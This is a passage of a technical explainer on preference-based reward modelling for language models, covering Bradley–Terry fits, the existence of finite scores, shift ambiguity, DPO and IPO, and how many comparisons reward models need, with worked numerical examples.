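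When every item has its own score, the loss is lowest when each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, a result Butler and Whelan credit to Fienberg. The Vienna students who chose between universities preferred London to Paris 186 times and London to Milan 221 times, for 407 wins in all. Fitting London, Paris and Milan together gives successive score gaps of about 0.70 and 0.69. With those gaps, London's expected wins are 185 against Paris and 222 against Milan, again 407. The individual counts shift by one because the three observed log-odds did not quite add up, and the fit spread the discrepancy across the pairs.

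### What the lowest loss guarantees

The argument about the sleep answers extends to a whole dataset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, group the comparisons by pair and ignore who won until the pairs are sorted. Suppose one response in a pair wins with probability p and the model predicts q. The average loss on that pair is

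−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

which splits into two parts. One is the value the expression takes at q = p, and no reward model can change it. The other is the KL divergence from the predicted win probability to the actual one:

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is the same measure as in the KL penalty, applied to two win probabilities instead of two policies. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. For the sleep answers, the fixed part is 0.582, and the divergence is 0.111 at a gap of 0, 0 at a gap of 1, and 0.083 at a gap of 2.

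Over the whole dataset, the ranking loss is therefore a constant plus the average divergence between actual and predicted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network can represent the true reward gaps, every divergence can be zero at once. The scores that minimize the loss then reproduce the win probability, and so the true reward gap, of every pair in the data. The weights don't affect the minimum in this case, but when no scores fit all the pairs, they determine which pairs are fit more closely.

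This is why a loss can recover the gaps in r* without including r* itself. However, the guarantee applies to the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, and a network trained on a finite sample may not get close to that. In one of Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, the true scores came from a small neural network and the reward model had the same architecture, so the assumptions held exactly. The predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons, and still off by 2.8 points with 131,072, about a thousand times as many.

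It also covers only the pairs in the data. In a *comparison graph*, each response is a point and each compared pair is a line. Adding up the gaps along a path gives the gap between its two ends. If no path joins two groups of responses, there is no basis for rating anything in one group against anything in the other, as Hunter (2004) points out in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. A reward model still scores responses unlike any that annotators saw, but those scores depend on how the network happens to generalise, and the theorem does not guarantee them.

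### When one response always wins

If the plan wins every time, the expected slope becomes σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite gap is optimal.

In chatbot data, one response usually wins every comparison of a pair, because annotators usually compare each pair only once. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The estimated reward gap between A and B is close to 1, but the estimated gap between A and C is plus infinity with probability 0.73 and minus infinity with probability 0.27. If it is minus infinity, a single unlucky verdict has made C the best response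 by an unlimited margin, and a policy trained on these scores without a KL penalty would always produce C.

In 1957, Lester Ford identified the condition under which there is exactly one best set of scores, once the zero point is fixed. In Hunter's statement of it, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first. Because either group can be called the second, each must have at least one win over the other. If group 1 won every comparison with group 2, adding the same amount to all the scores in group 1 would leave the predictions within each group unchanged and improve every prediction between them. Adding it again would improve them further, so the loss would have no minimum.

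Ford's condition can also be checked by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It holds if you can follow arrows from every item to every other. A pair doesn't need split verdicts for this to happen. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each, the arrows form a loop and the best fit is finite, with all three scores equal. If C had lost to A, no arrow would lead back to A, and the scores would spread apart without limit. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and one comparison per pair, a loop occurs only about 13% of the time. Otherwise, the verdicts are consistent with a single ranking and there is no finite fit.

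Choosing which pairs to compare cannot by itself ensure a finite fit. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that a connected comparison graph is not enough, and that Ford's condition can be checked only after the verdicts have been collected. Repeating each comparison makes a finite fit likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that, in every compared pair, each response wins at least once, which is more than Ford requires in a connected graph. For the three responses above, 50 comparisons per pair bring that chance to at least 98.9%, but developers of reward models rarely collect that many verdicts on one pair.

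### What stops the scores from growing

A large network can have the same problem across a whole dataset. Once it ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights in its last layer doubles all its scores and lowers the loss on every pair. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for losses that use graded judgements such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". If the model places every training example in its correct grade, the solutions are unbounded. They give this as the reason for adding *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme solutions.

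If a pair has one verdict and the developer adds a penalty of 0.05·d² to its loss, where d is the gap between the two rewards, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.6. With a penalty a tenth as large, it is lowest at 3.4. The verdict is the same in both cases, so it determines only the sign of the gap, and the developer's choice of penalty determines the size. Label smoothing also limits the gap, by replacing the certain verdict with a softer target. With a target of 90%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2.

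Early stopping takes even less computation. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train reward models for one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early helps by examining the first training step when all scores start equal. After that step, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, A would have about 461 net wins, B about −462 and C, after its lucky win, 1. A would therefore rank first, whereas full training would have put C's score infinitely far above A's.

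Counting net wins favours responses that were compared often. A response that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins and ranks above one that won 90 of 100, which has 80. Zhu and colleagues accept that such early scores may be far from the truth, and propose training for longer while moving each label towards the model's own prediction. For frequently compared pairs, the scores adjust before the labels move much, so the predicted win rate approaches the observed one. For rarely compared pairs, the labels move to an even split first, so the gap between the two scores stays near zero. To test this against a known reward, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons and trained smaller models on those labels. Under the ordinary loss, the smaller models began to overfit after one or two epochs. With the adjusted labels, their loss on unseen comparisons kept falling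 until it levelled off.

Shared parameters are the last of the three limits on the gap between scores, and the only one that brings in evidence about the gap's size. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that a single choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength, so standard training has to learn strength by generalising between comparisons. Suppose a reward model can use only one feature, whether a response is laid out as a plan. Annotators see 1,000 different prompts, each with one plan and one plain answer, and give one verdict on each. If the plans win 731 times, the feature's weight settles at 1. Although each pair has only one verdict, the 269 plans that lost keep down the scores of the 731 that won, because all the plans share that weight. A real network has billions of parameters and can eventually memorise individual verdicts. The losses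 then no longer limit the winning plans' scores, and the gaps start to grow again.

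## What comparisons leave undetermined, and when that does no harm

Comparisons provide information only about the gaps between scores, so the best-fitting scores are never unique, even with unlimited data. A reward model that scores the two sleep answers 2 and 1 fits any comparison of them exactly as well as one that scores them 102 and 101. This usually doesn't matter for training a policy, because both models lead to the same best policy, but it causes errors in some other uses of the scores.

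### A different constant for every prompt

Take any reward r and any function f that depends only on the prompt, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Because the reward gaps are equal, r and r′ predict the same win probability for every within-prompt comparison. This *shift ambiguity* allows a different shift for each prompt. For example, adding 100 to the reward for every answer to a question about sleep and subtracting 40 from the reward for every answer to a question about tax leaves the ranking loss unchanged.

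Nothing else is ambiguous if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the noise sets the unit. Suppose two rewards predict the same win probability for every pair of responses to a prompt. The logistic function always increases, so equal probabilities mean equal gaps, and rearranging the equality gives

r′(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁) = r′(x, y₂) − r(x, y₂)

The two rewards therefore differ by the same amount, f(x), on every response to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call such rewards equivalent and describe the ambiguity as a well-known property of this family of models.

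### Why the best policy stays the same

In RLHF, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. A policy's probabilities for a prompt x add up to 1, so adding f(x) to the reward of every response raises every policy's average reward on that prompt by exactly f(x). The KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so every policy's total also rises by f(x), and the best policy stays the same.

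We can also write the best policy down, which will be useful later. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. For one prompt, divide the objective by β and combine the logarithms:

Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y)/β − log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = Σ π(y|x) · log(π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x))

The sums run over all possible responses y. The terms π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) do not add up to 1, so call their total Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper policy:

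π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective divided by β then equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels and leaves π* unchanged.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model assigns three responses equal probability. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Rewards of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, although Z(x) rises from 3.7 to about 550.

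The shift can still slow training. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the direction of improvement from a few sampled responses, and raise the probability of each in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 102, 101 and 100, the basic version of such an algorithm strongly raises the probability of all three, and these increases cancel only over many samples. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this makes the estimates noisy, and note that earlier developers subtracted the reward of a human-written response to reduce the noise. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes how group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, handles the shift. Before updating the policy, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which removes any shift, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

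### A test for any source of data

Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot determine f(x), an amount added to the reward of every response to prompt x, but the best policy does not depend on it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a more general test. A data source is sufficient for a use if any two rewards that remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data give the same result in that use. Within-prompt comparisons pass this test for training a policy with a KL penalty. They fail it for a filter that accepts responses scoring above 5, because the same comparisons fit rewards of 2 and 1 as well as 7 and 6, and the filter would reject both responses in the first case but accept both in the second.

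One such pair of rewards is enough to show that no algorithm can fix the filter using the same comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous. Another kind of data might help, because two sources together are less ambiguous than either alone if each can separate some rewards that the other cannot.

Their results on comparisons concern tasks with many steps, such as a robot moving through a building. Each step earns a reward, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A person compares whole *trajectories*, sequences of situations and actions, with Bradley–Terry noise of a known size. These comparisons determine the total reward of each possible trajectory up to one shared constant, but constrain the rewards of individual steps much less. For example, we can assign each situation s a number Φ(s), equal for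 all starting situations, and add γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to each step's reward. Over a whole trajectory, each step subtracts the Φ that the previous step added, leaving only −Φ(start), so every total changes by the same amount and the comparisons stay the same.

The ambiguity almost disappears if people can also compare fragments of trajectories, including a single step against no steps. An empty fragment has a total reward of zero, which gives the scale a zero point. Only the rewards of steps that can never happen stay undetermined. Chatbot data leave far more undetermined, because annotators compare complete responses to one prompt, and this doesn't determine how the scores for one prompt relate to the scores for another. A different constant can be added to all the scores for each prompt without changing any comparison.

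These theorems assume unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the framework to cover wrong assumptions about behaviour in methods that infer rewards from demonstrations. They consider some error in these assumptions unavoidable in practice.

### Direct preference optimization

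Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits the shift ambiguity to train a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

This expresses the reward through the policy, but nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 fragments each. However, β·log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is a shift, and it cancels in the reward gap:

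r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β·log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

Putting this gap into the ranking loss, with the policy being trained in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β·log(π(winner|x)/π_ref(winner|x)) − β·log(π(loser|x)/π_ref(loser|x)))

A developer needs only four numbers per comparison: the probabilities that the policy and the reference model each give to the winner and the loser. The optimiser then adjusts the policy directly.

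In the three-response example, the best policy's probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, compared with 1/3 each under the reference model. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which are the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with 1.31 subtracted from each. DPO has therefore recovered the right gaps between rewards and set the zero point so that Z(x) equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of equivalent rewards contains one with this zero point, so writing the reward this way excludes nothing that one could learn from comparisons.

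Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on film reviews, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment as the true reward. At each level of KL divergence from the reference model, DPO achieved a higher true reward than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods aim at the same optimum for a given reward, so DPO's advantage must come from easier optimisation rather than better information about preferences. Azar and colleagues later proved that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided the ranking loss has a minimum.

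### Unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

The ranking loss has no minimum when one response wins every comparison. Azar and colleagues show that this can undo the KL penalty. The formula for π* multiplies the loser's probability relative to the winner's by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the gap grows without limit, the loser's probability goes to zero for any β. A larger β only delays this. With a gap of 10, raising β from 1 to 10 raises the factor from 0.00005 to 0.37, but if the gap then grows to 100, the factor falls back to 0.00005. The KL penalty therefore becomes weaker as preferences approach unanimity.

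The penalty can fail to restrain a policy even when true preferences are not unanimous, because the recorded preference for a pair compared only once is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues trained policies on three responses, comparing each pair once, with verdicts that formed a consistent ranking. The policy trained with DPO ended up always choosing the top response, however strong they made the penalty.

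*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) rewards a response for its win probability instead of its log-odds. Because a win probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty for departing from the reference policy still limits how far the policy moves. With two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, IPO's best policy chooses the preferred response 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO would choose it every time in all three cases. However, IPO maximises how often the policy's responses would beat those of the model that produced the data, which is not the same as maximising r*.

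Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. They tested the theory only on toy problems with three or four responses and no language model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) stresses a contrasting consequence of the same formula, that under a KL penalty the best policy never gives zero probability to a response the reference model can produce, and its probabilities stay within a bounded ratio of the reference model's. The two results are consistent because they involve rewards of different sizes. If the reward gaps within a prompt never exceed R, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(R/β), and in Azar and colleagues' example R is infinite. Sun and colleagues reply that such counterexamples show where the Bradley–Terry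 model can fail, while they study when it is correct. If it is correct and true rewards are finite, no preference is completely unanimous, and a response wins every comparison in the data only because the sample is small. The practical danger remains for DPO, which has no separate reward model to regularise and must rely on measures such as early stopping.

Large finite gaps cause a milder version of the problem. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would barely notice the difference, but the log-odds differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. They propose using the log-probability of beating the reference answer, log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference answer)), as the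 reward instead, which reduces the factor from 10 to 1.01.

### What the correct order is enough for

Wang and colleagues' transformation produces a different policy even though it leaves the ranking of responses to a prompt unchanged. This conflicts with the common claim, argued by Sun and colleagues, that a reward model need only be *order-consistent*, meaning that it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. Any order-consistent model is an increasing transformation of the true reward, and they write that such a transformation "won't affect optimization results".

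They have in mind methods that choose among sampled responses, and for those the claim is right. The simplest is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a developer draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking decides which one that is. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate this procedure, and its objective also depends on the rewards through their ranking alone. Optimisation with a KL penalty behaves differently:

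| Rewards for A, B and C | Best policy, KL penalty with β = 1 | Best of two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 55.6%, 33.3%, 11.1% |
| 7, 6, 5 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 55.6%, 33.3%, 11.1% |
| 10, 1, 0 | 99.98%, 0.01%, 0.005% | 55.6%, 33.3%, 11.1% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 36.7%, 33.2%, 30.1% | 55.6%, 33.3%, 11.1% |

All four reward functions rank the responses in the same order, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reward function in the third row makes the policy almost deterministic, and the one in the last row leaves it close to the reference model.

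Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the best policy for a reward that ranks responses in the correct order earns a higher average true reward than the reference model, provided that the responses are not all equally good and the reference can produce each of them. This holds because the formula for π* multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its score, which moves probability from worse responses to better ones.

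A policy with a higher average reward can still score worse once we subtract the penalty. In the table, the reference model earns an average true reward of 1 with no penalty, for a total of 1.00. The best policy for the true rewards reaches 1.31. The policy trained on 10, 1 and 0 earns an average true reward of almost 2, but its penalty is 1.10, which leaves 0.90. On the developer's chosen objective, training on an order-consistent reward model has therefore done worse than no training. A developer who cares only about average reward may be happy with this policy, but the KL penalty is there to guard against errors in the reward model, and it can't do that when the gaps between the learned rewards are too large.

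GRPO standardises the scores within each group, which removes differences of overall scale but preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. For a group of one A, one B and one C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, while 10, 1 and 0 become 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82, so the second set of rewards discourages response B, which the first left neutral.

Score gaps that are too small can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy tends to produce, training with a KL penalty becomes extremely slow, even if the model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores can then train a better policy in the same time. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The spread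 also depends on which responses the policy produces, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work poorly for another.

No single spacing of the scores is right for every purpose. *InfAlign* (2024) considers policies that developers combine with another procedure, such as best-of-N, after training. For these policies, the best transformation of the reward depends on the procedure, the starting model and the reward itself.

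### Uncertain outcomes and competing prompts

Knowing the order of outcomes is also not enough when an action can lead to several of them. Suppose an AI agent can take a safe action that always leads to outcome B, or a risky one that leads to A or C with equal probability. If the rewards of A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, the risky action is worth 5 on average and the safe one 1. If they are 10, 9 and 0, the risky action is still worth 5 but the safe one 9. Both sets of rewards have the same order, so the agent could not learn which action is better from any number of noiseless comparisons between outcomes.

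Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their test. Most of the data sources they study are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are the notable exception because they reveal only the order of outcomes, which is not enough when the environment is random. Bradley–Terry comparisons are sufficient, since the rate of mistakes reveals the gaps between outcomes. A shift does no harm, because adding 100 to every outcome adds 100 to the average value of both actions.

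Training a language model involves a similar choice between prompts. The model answers all of them with one set of parameters, so a change that improves some answers may make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. One model fixes a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another polishes the style on the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only which response won can always pick the best model. They also tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run to see whether such trade-offs occur. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Overfitting could explain some of those increases.

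Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* how large the loss can be. In their model, a pretrained network has a set of strategies for answering, and further training teaches it which to use on which prompts, although it cannot tell all prompts apart. Even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, any training method can end up with only a fraction of the achievable value, and in the worst case this fraction shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of strategies. They think this hurts reasoning in particular. Checking and backtracking makes most answers slightly longer and worse, so it loses most comparisons, but it occasionally prevents a serious mistake.

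Noise restores some of the missing information, but only if one point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it is. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The win probabilities are almost equal, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns similar gaps to improvements of very different importance, and the developer has no common unit for comparing gaps across prompts. The shift f(x) is again harmless, because it adds the same amount to every policy's average over all prompts.

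### Where the shift does matter

The shift does harm whenever someone compares scores from different prompts or with a fixed number. Suppose one prompt has two wrong answers and another has two excellent ones. A reward model can score the wrong answers 8 and 7 and the excellent ones 2 and 1 without increasing its ranking loss. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring half of these four responses as training data will then keep both wrong answers. Sun and colleagues' definition of *order consistency* rules this out because it also covers responses to different prompts. Comparisons within prompts cannot establish this property, but comparisons between prompts could.

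Fixed thresholds fail for the same reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct. Systems that use the score to decide which model should handle a request, or whether a response is safe to release, need a calibration step to convert it into one. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking predictions on unseen pairs, calibration and the trained policy's behaviour rather than reading the raw score as an absolute utility. *Poolwise* (2026) examines whether a reward model's performance within prompts predicts the quality of the responses it selects from a pool that mixes prompts.

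Even on a single prompt, the shift can affect the result if the scores go through a further calculation, as they do in *ensembles*, which combine several reward models to reduce errors. Suppose one model gives A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 10 and 12. A cautious developer who uses the lower score for each response will rank A first, 2 against 1. Subtracting 20 from the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but it puts B first, −8 against −10. The average of the two models puts B ahead by 0.5 in both cases. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that minimums and medians are meaningless for this reason, and adds a small penalty to the ranking loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

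Non-linear transformations of the reward also make the policy depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, so Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer before applying log σ. Without that step, and with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of 41.7%, 34.6% and 23.7% under the resulting policy. Adding 5 to each reward would make the policy almost uniform, even though the differences between the rewards stay the same. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference answer. For helpfulness, they sample 64 responses from the starting model and subtract an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores.

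A developer can also shift the scores so that they average zero on each prompt. This gives every score a definite value, but the better of two wrong answers can then get the same score as the better of two excellent ones. Subtracting the score of a reference answer gives a margin that is easier to interpret. A margin of 1 means that the response should beat the reference answer 73% of the time, whatever the prompt, so a fixed threshold on the margin makes sense. The quality of the accepted responses still depends on the quality of the reference answer for each prompt.

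## How one comparison per response can be enough

Reward modelling uses far fewer comparisons than the minimum in ranking theory. Sun and colleagues explain that estimating a separate score for each of N items from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and that the best known methods need about N(log N)³. Chatbot leaderboards have far more than either number. In the 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous chatbots, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each, while 130 × log 130 is only about 630. A reward model scores responses instead of chatbots, and annotators usually see each response once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. For 80,000 responses, that is 40,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 900,000.

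The logarithm appears because random pairing leaves some items without any comparison until the total reaches roughly half of N log N, and an item that has never been compared can't be ranked. Choosing pairs carefully lowers the minimum to N − 1, the smallest number of lines that can connect N points, but one comparison per response gives only N/2. The comparison graph of a typical preference dataset is therefore a set of separate pairs. No chain of comparisons connects the sleep plan to any response outside its own pair, and a single verdict within the pair fails Ford's condition, so it doesn't give a finite gap either. Ranking four to nine responses per prompt, as InstructGPT's annotators did, replaces the pairs with small clusters but adds no lines between them.

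### Weights that many responses share

A reward model can learn from one comparison per response because it computes every score from features, using the same weights for every response, so a comparison on one prompt also changes the scores of responses to all the other prompts. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of d features, and the comparisons have to determine d weights instead of a separate score for each of N responses.

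Suppose the true reward depends on only two features, whether the answer is correct (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words:

r* = w_c · correct + w_l · length

with w_c = 1.5 and w_l = 0.5. Annotators compare 2,000 pairs, each on a different prompt. Every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, 100 words apart in length. In half the pairs the correct answer is the longer one, so the reward gap is w_c + w_l, and it wins 881 times out of 1,000. In the other half it is the shorter one, the gap is w_c − w_l, and it wins 731 times out of 1,000. The log-odds are 2 and 1. Adding the two equations gives 2w_c = 3 and subtracting them gives 2w_l = 1, which recovers both weights although no response appeared twice.

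The weights also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If two correct answers differ in length by 100 words, the longer one should win 62% of the time. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a correct one should win half the time.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, use nearly the same example, with four items in two separate pairs and two shared features, to show that a disconnected comparison graph can still determine every weight. Whether the comparisons determine the weights depends only on the differences in features within each compared pair. In the example these differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which point in different directions. In general, determining d weights requires feature differences in d independent directions.

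Now suppose that the correct answer is always the longer one. Every pair then has the difference (1, 1), and the comparisons determine only the sum w_c + w_l = 2. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit perfectly, as do 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. Weights of 0 and 2 reward length alone, and would give a wrong answer an 88% chance of being preferred to a correct one that is 100 words shorter. More comparisons of the same kind would not rule these weights out.

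Training still returns some answer. If the optimiser starts from zero, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so both weights end at 1. Li and Xu's remedy for undetermined weights, which sets the part that the compared pairs cannot determine to zero, gives the same result. The fitted model then treats a correct answer and a wrong one 100 words longer as equals, although annotators would prefer the correct one 73% of the time. If the developer had measured length in single words, the difference would be (1, 100), length would receive nearly all the credit, and the model would favour the wrong answer. How a model divides credit between features that always occur together therefore depends on how it represents them. (Whether annotators ought to reward length at all is a separate matter.)

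Features in real data are usually correlated but not identical, which makes the weights less precise. When the correct answer is shorter in half of the 2,000 pairs, each weight has a standard error of 0.06. The standard error rises to 0.12 if the correct answer is shorter in only 5% of the pairs, and to 0.25 if it is shorter in 1%.

Even when the feature differences determine every weight, the verdicts may not allow a finite fit. If the correct answer had won all 2,000 comparisons, w_c could grow without limit, just as a separate score does when one response always wins. Li and Xu derive a number of comparisons above which an unregularised fit exists with high probability, and this number depends on the chosen pairs. For weighted sums, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that the squared error falls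 roughly as d/n in the directions that the comparisons cover, where n is the number of comparisons. This rate doesn't depend on the number of responses, so a developer can collect new responses for every comparison without making the weights harder to estimate.

### A convergence theorem for neural networks

A person had to choose correctness and length as features. A reward model instead starts from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a prompt and response, and learns how the reward depends on those numbers. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of Sun, Shen and Ton's paper (2025), proves that this works with enough comparisons.

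They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the embedding is fixed, has d numbers, and contains everything the true reward depends on. The function from embedding to reward is unknown but smooth. Let s measure its smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. Very lopsided comparisons must also be rare. The share of pairs in which one side's win probability is below t may be at most a constant times t^α, with α between 0 and 1, so a larger α means fewer near-certain outcomes. Finally, the network has to grow with the data while most of its connections stay at zero, and training has to bring the loss close to the lowest the network can reach. Under these conditions,

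average divergence ≤ C · B · L · (log n)² · n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d))

The left-hand side is the KL divergence from the predicted win probability to the true one, averaged over pairs, with each log-ratio capped at B so that no single pair can make the average infinite. L is the network's depth, and C is a constant. As n grows, the right-hand side goes to zero and the predicted reward gaps approach the true ones over most of the embedding space, so the learned reward converges to the true reward up to an added constant.

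The formula again does not include N, the number of responses. It has d rather than 2d, even though each comparison involves two embeddings, because one network scores both responses. A network that took in both embeddings at once and predicted the winner would have a slower guaranteed rate of convergence, and would not produce a score for a single response.

The theorem shows that one comparison per response can be enough, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many comparisons are needed. With s = 2, α = 1 and d = 4, the exponent is −1/2, so quadrupling the data halves the bound, ignoring logarithms. But even a small language model's embeddings have around 2,000 numbers, and with d = 2,000 the exponent is about −0.002, so halving the bound takes 2⁵⁰¹ times as much data. Reward models learn far faster than that, presumably because real rewards depend on embeddings in a much simpler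 way than the theorem allows. A weighted sum of the embedding's numbers often predicts preferences fairly well.

Two of the conditions also differ from common practice. The theorem assumes a small network trained on top of a fixed embedding, but developers usually train the whole language model, so the features change along with the weights. The theorem also averages over pairs like those in the training data. If each of those pairs compares two responses to the same prompt, the theorem covers only reward gaps between responses to the same prompt.

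*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds a different quantity, the *regret* of a policy that acts on the learned reward, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. The bound relies on an assumption about how clear the preferences in the data are, and it is tighter when few comparisons are nearly even.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

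For separate scores, the choice of pairs can change the error by orders of magnitude even when every item is connected to every other. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied N items whose true scores lie within a known range, with n comparisons spread evenly over the lines of a comparison graph. They worked out how the total squared error in the N scores grows in the worst case:

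| Comparison graph | Total squared error, up to a constant | Standard error of one gap, N = 100, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (every pair) | N²/n | 0.20, any two items |
| Star (one item against all others) | N²/n | 0.28, two outer items |
| Path (a single chain) | between N³/n and N⁴/n | 2.0, the two ends |

The last column is calculated for items of nearly equal quality. A star with 100 items has 99 lines, so each line gets about 101 comparisons, and the estimated log-odds between the two items it joins have a standard error of 0.20. Any two outer items are two lines apart, which raises the standard error to 0.28. The path also has 99 lines with about 101 comparisons each, but its ends are 99 lines apart, so the errors accumulate between them. In the complete graph, each pair has only about two comparisons, but the estimate of each gap also uses 98 indirect routes through a third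 item.

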